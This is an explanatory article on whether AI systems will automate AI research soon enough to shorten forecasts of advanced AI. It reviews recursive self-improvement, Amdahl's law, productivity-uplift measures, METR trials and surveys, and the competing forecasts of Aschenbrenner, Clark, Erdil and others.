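# Skepticism that AI will automate AI research soon enough to shorten timelines

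## How AI research could speed itself up, and what skeptics dispute

AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development tasks that people used to do. It matters to forecasters because AI systems that do enough of this work could speed up the development of better systems, which could then speed up research further. Many people who expect very capable AI within a few years count on this feedback loop. Skeptics mostly grant that AI tools help AI researchers, but they doubt that the help will come soon enough or be large enough to shorten timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a specified level of capability.

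Several leading AI companies report that AI already writes most of their new code, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the policy institute RAND. The paper adds that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor, and that nobody outside the companies can tell how much faster the work goes as a result.

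### What goes into AI research

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the computers and monitor training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose which ideas to try next.

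A typical AI research project starts with an idea, such as a change to the way a model learns. Someone codes it, trains one small model with the change and another without it, and compares the two. If the change helps, the team tries it at a larger scale, and if it still helps, they include it in the training run for the next release. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) that this job is fairly simple compared with other jobs, and that people do all of it on a computer, so an AI system would not need a robot body or wet lab to take it over.

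AI research requires people, data and computing power ("compute"). Researchers use experiment compute to test ideas and inference compute to run existing models, including those that now work as coding assistants. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

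Models get better partly because companies use more compute to train them, an amount that has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. They also improve through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that produce a more capable model from the same compute. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the training compute needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The yearly gain in efficiency is uncertain. Published estimates range from 1.5-fold (for small models) to about threefold for pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, and reach tenfold for the whole process.

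The product of efficiency and training compute is "effective compute". If methods become three times as efficient in a year and training compute grows fourfold, effective compute grows twelvefold. AI systems that do research can raise the efficiency term directly. They cannot do the same for the compute term, which depends on chip factories, power supply and money. (Better models do earn revenue that buys more chips, but that is a slower loop.)

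### From Good's argument to the present loop

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Aschenbrenner reprints this argument at the head of his chapter.

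That last step needs a premise Good didn't supply. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 percent better, the next improvement is 2.5 percent, and so on. Each machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the series levels off about 21 percent above its starting point. The philosopher David Chalmers stated a premise in 2010 that would prevent this. His "proportionality thesis", quoted in Cunningham (2026), *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Much of the current dispute is about whether anything like this is true of AI research.

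In its current form the loop runs through a company and its data centers:

1. The company trains a model, whose capability depends on training compute, data and the efficiency of the methods.
2. It runs many copies of the model on its inference compute, as engineers and researchers.
3. The copies, with whatever people still work beside them, propose ideas, write code, run experiments and read the results. Some of the experiments turn up better methods.
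4. With those methods, the same training compute yields a more capable model.
5. The company puts the new model to work in place of the old one, and the next round of research goes faster.

None of these steps requires a new chip, which is why people use the term "software intelligence explosion" for runaway progress from better algorithms alone, with hardware held fixed.

Aschenbrenner estimated that by 2027 the available hardware could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. Algorithmic efficiency was rising roughly threefold a year, and he thought the automated researchers could fit ten years of such gains into one, for a 100,000-fold improvement. Even this bullish calculation assumes a large loss, since a million times more research effort makes progress only ten times faster. He called the tenfold speedup conservative, and he named limited compute for experiments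 as the most important bottleneck. His disagreement with skeptics is therefore partly about how large the losses are.

Made-up figures can illustrate the effect on timelines. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a milestone needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's models. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the milestone is 3.7 years away. If AI systems make algorithmic progress three times as fast, efficiency rises 27-fold a year instead of threefold, while training compute still grows fourfold. The wait then drops to about two years, rather than to a third of its original length, because training compute grows no faster than before. If AI systems take over the research only at the end of the third year, the milestone arrives about four months sooner than it would without automation.

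### Measuring the parts of the loop

The most widely cited measure of capability is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic, the time horizon on software tasks was about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

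The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise the output of a researcher or engineer. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. These were self-reports, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Timelines depend on the research speedup, the factor by which AI assistance raises the pace of AI progress as a whole. It is usually smaller than uplift, because an engineer who writes code four times as fast may still wait a week for an experiment to finish.

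Economists describe each link in the loop with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows a one percent change in an input when other inputs stay the same. If one percent more research staff brings half a percent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues draw the loop as arrows from algorithmic efficiency to capability and from capability back to algorithmic improvements, and multiply the elasticities along it to get its strength. Two links of 0.5 and 0.4 make a loop of strength 0.2. One weak link therefore weakens the whole loop, so skeptics can focus on a single step, such as running experiments, and grant most of the others.

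### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

All this is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, popularized the phrase in the 2000s for the idea of a "seed AI" that would understand and modify itself. The phrase now has several meanings, which METR sorts in a research note. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use it for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic reserve it for full autonomy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, requires feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

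The term "recursive self-improvement" is used in different senses. In May 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* applied it to AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, and reported that Anthropic saw signs of this. In June an Anthropic essay defined it as an AI system designing and developing its successor with no human help, and stated that "we are not there yet". The two statements are compatible, but a reader who saw only the headlines might think they conflict. Clark distinguished the senses in his newsletter that month. In his "maximalist" version, an AI system designs its own successor, and in his "prosaic" version, the productivity of AI companies compounds. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complain that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" are used for fundamentally different ambitions.

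Cunningham and colleagues avoid recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a technical term, and narrower terms are indeed clearer. AI research automation means that AI does some or all of the research tasks. Research speedup means that research progresses faster. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in human labor, compute or other outside inputs, though it may eventually run into a bottleneck.

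### Three claims that come apart

The argument that the loop will shorten timelines usually bundles together three claims:

- AI systems will soon do most or all of AI research.
- Once they do, AI progress will go much faster.
- The faster progress will keep feeding itself and go on accelerating.

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert expects automation soon but rejects self-sustaining acceleration. He writes that engineering "is becoming automated today" and that basic model research will follow. He argues that a runaway loop would require models to keep producing better models, with each generation yielding larger gains than the last and no loss of efficiency. He thinks friction breaks these conditions, because more agents working on one problem repeat more work and because people still decide who gets the compute. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential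 in hindsight.

Automation could shorten timelines even if the acceleration does not sustain itself. If automation doubled the pace of AI progress once and then had no further effect, every milestone still ahead would arrive in half the remaining time. A skeptic about timelines therefore has to show that the speedup will be small or late. A skeptic can also consistently hold that full automation would set off an intelligence explosion but is decades away.

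Clark is among the forecasters who expect automation soonest. Axios reported in May 2026 that he saw a better than 60 percent chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, took the opposite view in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, published shortly after the launch of GPT-5 in 2025. He said AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on its own. That premise has become much harder to defend, since by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged.

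Erdil separately argues that research effort alone will not drive enormous progress, because AI also needs compute and energy. Tom Davidson of the research nonprofit Forethought thinks a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year is possible, though he calls limited compute the strongest objection to his view. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who often writes with Sayash Kapoor, expects the need for real-world data to limit how fast AI can improve. Davidson answers that the most relevant data are examples of people doing AI research, which AI companies produce themselves. The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that an intelligence explosion is under way.

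Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors went furthest in forecasting the full loop. Their 2025 scenario *AI 2027* runs from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and then to an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves but doubts that general superintelligence will follow soon after the automation of AI research. He argues that a system could become very good at improving AI and remain much weaker at other things.

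## Whether AI research would be automated early or late

Forecasters who count on the feedback loop usually assume that AI research will be one of the first jobs AI takes over completely. AI systems could then speed up their own development while people still do most of the economy's work. If AI instead takes over AI research after most other office jobs, the loop will start too late to speed up the automation of those jobs.

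### The case for early automation

Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that "we don't need to automate everything—just AI research". He thought machines could supply the ideas as well as the labor, because some of the biggest advances of the previous decade had been so simple. One was to rescale the numbers that pass through a neural network, and another was to add a layer's input back to its output. Extending the trends of the time, he expected AI systems to match or pass the best human researchers by the end of 2027. He allowed that the last tenth of the job might be especially hard and that people would remain a bottleneck until AI could do it, which he guessed would add a couple of years.

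Much of the work also has measurable results, such as whether a program runs or a model's test score goes up. AI companies can use such results as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. The companies employ experts who can design these tasks, and, as Davidson points out, they produce examples of AI research themselves. Any success also benefits them directly by improving their next model. The startup Recursive Superintelligence raised $500 million from investors to automate AI research.

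*Automating AI Research*, the May 2026 issue of Clark's newsletter, contains the current case for early automation. Clark did not expect a model to build its successor that year, but he thought a model well behind the leaders might do so within a year or two. Many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take a person a few hours, and AI systems could already handle software tasks of that length. One agent could also supervise several others.

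Clark's most important premise is that researchers mostly advance the field by taking a system that works, training it at a larger scale, fixing what breaks and scaling up again. He grants that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, but he thinks it could improve itself without them, though more slowly.

He concludes that AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but says it is not yet clear how much of AI research it can automate. His forecast for 2028 therefore depends on models either learning to supply ideas or turning out not to need many, and he offers little evidence for either.

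### The case for late automation

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI before they founded Mechanize, think people underestimate how much a job involves. In April 2025 Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people suppose a travel agent's job is to book flights and hotels, when that is only a small part of it. Patel objected that everything else one does on a computer is made up of things like booking a flight. Erdil replied that everything a person does in the world is made up of body movements, and the hard part is putting them together. He also brought up Claude's attempts to play *Pokémon Red*. Claude got stuck for 48 hours in a cave called Mount Moon, though it could probably have told a player how to get out.

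Erdil and Matthew Barnett applied this argument to research in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. O\*NET, a US database of occupations, lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of them, including only one of the five most important. A system that did the whole job would also have to use ordinary software, coordinate with colleagues and keep a complex project on course for a long time. They argue that by the time AI can do all that, it will already have taken over a large share of more routine jobs.

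Medical scientists are a poor comparison for AI researchers because AI researchers don't handle toxic samples. Aschenbrenner had already distinguished AI research from biology for this reason. But AI researchers have to coordinate with colleagues and keep long projects on course, so that part of the argument applies to them too.

Training a model in these skills is also hard, because nobody knows how to score them automatically. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) give the examples of following a customer's vague instructions, writing code that others can maintain, and avoiding early decisions that cause trouble later. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments meant to fill this gap, so it has a commercial interest in the diagnosis. They expected AI to write the vast majority of code soon without eliminating engineers, much as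 compilers took over writing nearly all machine code decades ago. Software engineering might then be one of the first white-collar jobs that AI starts to automate and one of the last that it automates fully. They predicted the high share of AI-written code now seen at Anthropic, so it is not evidence against their view that automating the whole job will take longer.

Erdil and Barnett also dispute the motive for automating AI research early. They cite an official US estimate that privately funded research and development added about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Including public research roughly doubles the figure, but the total still accounts for only about 20 percent of the growth in output per worker. US employers spend about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, and a company that funds research captures only part of its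 value. An AI company should therefore earn more by automating ordinary work than by automating research.

These are averages for the whole economy, though, and whether an AI company has a competitive product depends on its own research. OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute spent on internal coding, which suggests that at least one company is willing to use scarce chips this way.

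### Why Erdil expects decades

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put his median estimate for the full automation of remote work at about 20 years away. He starts by comparing the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia with the pay for jobs that people can do from home, which is about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and, by his estimate, roughly $20 trillion worldwide. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach the worldwide figure in seven or eight years.

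Erdil expects growth to slow before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. If the growth rate of AI revenue falls by around 30 percent with each doubling, full automation is decades away. He gave full automation about a 30 percent chance of arriving within ten years.

His other estimate starts from computing power. Computers far outperform people at tasks evolution never prepared people for, but have a much smaller lead at tasks people do well, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. By Erdil's figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of work done by Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that writes reports. He therefore assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computation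 as the brains it replaces. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for each brain, humanity's total is about 10²⁵. Nvidia's data center chips supplied about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, or 1/2,500 of that total. In 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year could buy ten times the human total.

Both estimates concern all remote work everywhere. An AI company replacing only its own researchers would need computing power equal to that of a few thousand human brains, and it already has many times that much. Erdil's late date for AI research therefore depends on his separate claim that AI research is not much easier to automate than remote work in general. He calls his arguments against a runaway software loop "not very strong" and gives about a 10 percent chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles.

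Besiroglu's forecast was somewhat earlier than the 2045 that Erdil gave Patel. He counted roughly one major new ability every three years, first games, then language, then reasoning, while training compute grew by nine or ten factors of ten. He thought compute might grow by only three or four more factors of ten before its cost took up a sizable share of world output. He thought AI still lacked coherence over long tasks, the ability to act independently, and a full grasp of images and other media.

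The first of these has advanced faster than his count would suggest, at least in software. About a year later, according to Anthropic, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Besiroglu had already said that long tasks in specific software environments would not be enough to change his mind. He wanted to see, among other things, an AI finish a newly released computer game that it had never read about.

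### The researcher's job, task by task

A list of the tasks in AI research gives a more direct test. In June 2026 Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published one in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It has six categories and over sixty tasks. One category covers running things, for instance, and includes watching training runs for faults, keeping large clusters of chips healthy and keeping released models available to users. They split a task in two wherever AI might plausibly automate the parts at very different times, and they rated each one from 0 to 5:

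- 0: AI adds nothing.
- 1: AI is occasionally convenient.
- 2: AI gives meaningful help, but a person mostly drives.
- 3: AI "collaborates", doing large chunks under close direction.
- 4: AI "leads", doing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves.
- 5: AI works alone, or nearly so.

Clark's survey of benchmarks shows which tasks moved fastest.

| Task | Early result | Later result | Human result |
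|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a published paper's code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 | not given |
| Entering machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 | not given |
| Speeding up a small training program (Anthropic's test) | 2.9-fold, May 2025 | 52-fold, April 2026 | 4-fold in 4 to 8 hours |
| Fine-tuning small models (PostTrainBench) | not given | 25–28%, April 2026 | 51% |

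All four tests set a goal and score the result. CORE-Bench also supplies the paper's code and data, so a high score shows that a system can set up and run an experiment but is little evidence that it could have designed one. PostTrainBench leaves more of the method open, and the best systems scored about half as well on it as the professionals who had tuned the same models. Clark himself notes that kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip, may suit AI unusually well because their results are so easy to check. The pattern fits what AI researchers told Owen two years earlier for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024). They judged engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

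Benchmarks leave out much of the job, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success. Anthropic has tried to measure the whole job by applying Epoch's scale to its internal records, including Slack messages. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was fully autonomous. Roughly two thirds was at the "collaborates" level itself, where Claude does large pieces of the work while a person directs it closely.

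This is a company's measurement of its own product. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that there is no standard method yet, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. Still, a change from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is probably at least partly real. The change is in how much Claude does under supervision, while the top level requires a system to find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person.

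"AI research" covers several thresholds, so people who agree about existing systems can still give very different dates for its automation. In late 2025, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separated some of these thresholds by describing how AI could take over research engineering, then all of AI research and development, then most white-collar work that can be done remotely. At the second threshold, AI could advance the field without human help at least as fast as people would. To show what Anthropic's forecast would require, the post sketched a schedule that placed the three milestones in December 2026, February 2027 and March 2027. It gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6 percent chance. Erdil would also expect the last two milestones to fall close together, but decades later.

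### Whether narrow research skill is enough

An AI system might not need every skill that a human researcher has. Denain and colleagues give the example of writing a memo to summarize results, which AI systems could skip if they had other ways to communicate. They also concede that future systems might make progress in ways so unlike human research that a list of human tasks would not cover them. Patel put a similar argument to Besiroglu, saying that much of AI progress consists of separate improvements to software libraries, kernels, optimizers and training environments, which many AI workers could pursue in parallel. Besiroglu said that this logic "seems fine" but objected that discoveries get harder to make and that testing them takes computing power. These objections are separate from the one about breadth.

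Erdil answers that real workplaces are messier than descriptions of research as writing code and interpreting experiments suggest. A system with only narrow skills would leave gaps for people to fill, and those people would limit the pace. To fill those gaps itself, the system would need the abilities that most other office jobs require. Anthropic's figures are compatible with this view, since Claude does a great deal of the work there and people still direct or supervise all of it, but they are equally compatible with Aschenbrenner's long tail of a couple of years.

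Even if Erdil is right about the abilities, a company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, while banks and hospitals may take years to adopt it. A general remote worker could therefore transform AI research before it transformed the economy. The order-of-automation argument also doesn't imply a date, so anyone who expects a general remote worker by 2030 can accept it and still expect automated AI research by then. Besiroglu came close to saying this when Patel asked how likely runaway software progress would be if general human-level AI arrived in 2027. He answered "quite high", because such an early date would mean that software progress had produced much of the advance.

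## Why faster coding does not mean equally faster research

Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, but coding is only part of a researcher's job. How much AI speeds up research depends on how large that part is and on what researchers do with the time they save.

### The limit on partial automation

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 40 go to coding and 60 to everything else. If AI makes coding eight times as fast and changes nothing else, the coding takes 5 hours and the whole project takes 65, so the researcher finishes about 1.54 times as many projects in a year. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 60 hours, so the researcher could finish no more than 1.67 times as many.

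This limit is known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, by the blogger mempko, explains that the computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented the idea in 1967 as a limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program. The same arithmetic applies to organizations. Anthropic reports that people there could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so human review became a new bottleneck.

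Because of Amdahl's law, a skeptic can accept very large coding speedups and still expect research to go only modestly faster. But this limit holds only if AI doesn't speed up the other 60 hours of work. If AI made that work just 1.3 times as fast, the project would take about 51 hours and output would rise to 1.95 times its original level, more than infinitely fast coding alone could achieve.

### How the gain can exceed the limit

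The calculation above assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same kind of project. Cheap code is a reason to choose differently. Someone who used to spend a day deciding which of five analyses to code might now code all five. A May 2026 note by METR (2026) separates three measures of uplift that differ once people change their mix of work:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times longer the work people did before AI would take without AI than with it.
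- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the work people choose to do now that they have AI.
- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable a person's output becomes.

Uplift in value should fall between the old-task and new-task measures. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) derives this ordering from a model of a person who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to produce the most value. The old-task measure is too low because it ignores the benefit of moving to work that AI has made faster. The new-task measure is too high because it includes work that nobody would have done by hand.

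METR describes an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes) in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. If AI halves the time for a pull request and the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, the day's output becomes four documents and eight pull requests. The old workload would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new workload would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises 1.41-fold. These measures differ more when AI has a larger effect. In a second example, where AI cuts a pull request from five hours to one, the uplift is 1.67 for old tasks, 2.24 for value and 3 for new tasks.

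How far value can rise above the Amdahl figure depends on how well extra code can replace other work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At higher values, a researcher can make up for less of one with more of the other. The table applies a standard formula, used by Thomas Kwa of METR, to the researcher who spent 40 percent of the time coding and now codes eight times as fast.

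| Elasticity of substitution | Share of time spent coding afterwards | Increase in code written | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 8% | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 19% | 3.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 | 40% | 8-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 2 | 84% | 17-fold | 3.8-fold |

The same coding speedup can therefore mean anything from a 1.5-fold to a 3.8-fold gain in research output.

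METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time it would once have taken suggests. Reported time savings on such work can be very large. According to Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic says this work wouldn't otherwise have happened, so the four years are a poor measure of what the company gained, which is the value of having fewer of those errors.

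### What eight times as much code implies

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this line count almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that it doesn't reward people for how many lines they write.

In July 2026 Kwa worked out what the eightfold rise would imply for researcher uplift, by which he means how much faster researchers would have to work, at everything they do, to be as productive without AI. He made four main assumptions:

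- Researchers spent half their time coding before AI.
- AI speeds up coding and nothing else.
- Researchers divide their time so as to get the most research value.
- A line of new code is as useful as a line of old code.

With an elasticity of substitution of one, research output is multiplied by the increase in code raised to the power of the original coding share. Kwa uses an eightfold increase in code and an original coding share of one half, which gives an uplift of 2.83.

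Unlike the results in the table above, this result hardly depends on the elasticity, because Kwa starts from how much code people produced, not from how fast they coded. If the elasticity is 0.5, researchers respond to faster coding by moving their time to other work, so producing eight times as much code would require coding to be about 23 times as fast. The time this freed would give an uplift of 2.75. If the elasticity is 2, they spend most of their time coding, so a 4.8-fold speedup is enough to explain the extra code, and the uplift is 2.91. The two uplifts are close because the observed increase in code happens to be near 7.4, the square of the mathematical constant e. The elasticity would matter more if the increase were very different.

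The derivation also rules out a strict version of Amdahl's law, given Kwa's other assumptions. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, and coding had taken half of researchers' time, even instant coding could have at most doubled their code output. An eightfold rise means researchers have changed what they do, or many of the new lines are worth less than the old.

Kwa also tried a version in which AI helps less with important code than with unimportant code, and got 2.33 to 2.66. His best guess for the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is about 2.5, and he thinks help with other tasks could raise the total.

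Kwa's estimate depends more on the share of their time researchers spent coding than on the elasticity. He set the share at one half because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is quite unsure of it. The same calculation gives an uplift of 2.3 if the share is 40 percent and exactly 2 if it is a third, so his conclusion that uplift exceeds 2 holds only if researchers spent more than a third of their time coding.

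Some of the extra lines may also reflect wordier code. In METR's early-2025 trial of AI tools, developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. If the true factor at Anthropic is 1.83, the middle of that range, useful code has increased 4.4-fold and the uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. In late 2025, when AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, output per person was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 and then 8 times that level over the next two quarters, and he sees no sign that the newer models are much wordier than their predecessors.

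The extra code that people write with AI may not be useful. Kwa says that people at METR now write a lot of code they would never have written by hand, such as code to diagram how a project's tasks depend on one another, or to redo all of a project's statistics as a single sanity check. People may also write more code than is useful because working with AI is fun.

His colleague Nate Rush thinks these problems are large enough to invalidate the result. Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but objects to concluding so much from one number. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also questions which employees the figure covers, since Anthropic counts everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, and some of them may not do research.

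Rush makes the stronger argument about how much the evidence can support. The difference between 1.6 and 2.8 depends on how much of the new code is worth having, which Anthropic could investigate with its internal records but outsiders cannot. But even Rush's figures imply a substantial gain, so they don't support the view that AI has barely made researchers more productive.

Epoch AI tried to avoid the problem of counting lines by estimating effort. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each of 7,524 merged pull requests from the public code repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It then added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day. In the second quarter of 2025, 2 percent of these daily totals exceeded 24 hours. A year later, 8 percent did.

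The three estimates are rough. On the typical pull request, the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently. In METR's terms, the result measures uplift on new tasks.

### What randomized trials found

A trial can avoid some of these problems by having the same people work with and without AI. METR ran one between February and June 2025, in which 16 software developers did 246 tasks on projects they were already working on (Fortune, 2025). METR decided at random whether a developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

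Skeptics often cited the slowdown that METR (2025) measured, but it concerns tools that are now well over a year old. The gap between the measured effect and what developers believed is the more lasting result. METR considered emphasizing this gap in the title of its main graph because the evidence for it was stronger. The confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero but stayed far from what the developers had predicted beforehand and estimated afterwards.

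METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers now took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), while the new developers took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). These are speedups of about 1.22-fold and 1.04-fold, but neither is clearly different from no speedup.

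METR's estimates of how much AI speeds up developers are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and these were likely the people who expected the most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

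Agents also make it harder to measure how long a task takes. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed up developers materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure the speedup.

However, METR noted that the selection problem seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, so it is hard to see how a measured speedup of 1.04 or 1.22 could reflect a true average of 4 for late 2025. The trials also covered open-source software development, while AI research includes much other work. A trial comparing the same AI researchers with and without AI would be far more informative, but The Decoder noted in an account of METR's work that such a trial is hard to organize. An AI company would have to take its best tool away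 from some of its staff for long enough to see a difference.

### What people say about their own productivity

Because trials are becoming unreliable, much of the recent evidence consists of people's own estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how much AI changed the speed and value of their work. To measure value, it asked how many months they would have needed without AI to match the value of last month's work, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. The median estimates were that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and its speed by 3.

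METR had expected the speed figure to be higher because of task substitution. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to make a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI makes no difference to the rest of their work. The speed uplift is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9, even though the website may add almost nothing to the research.

Even the value estimates are probably too high. Respondents recalled an uplift of 1.3 in March 2025, put the current figure at 2, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. Developers in METR's first trial, which was centered on March 2025, also believed their uplift was about 1.3, although they were actually slower. They were different people from the survey's respondents, but their results show that people can sincerely report an uplift of 1.3 when they have gained nothing.

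Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by only two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

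Anthropic's fourfold figure from March 2026 also appears in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The question was about projects that people would have worked on anyway, so the answer should be close to uplift on old tasks, the most conservative of the three measures. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys are thinking of their current tasks instead, which would raise their answers. In the same system card, as quoted by Kwa, Anthropic judged the overall acceleration "well short" of a doubling and said it was concentrated in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgment. The fourfold figure and this judgment could both be true, since the pace of progress also depends on computing power.

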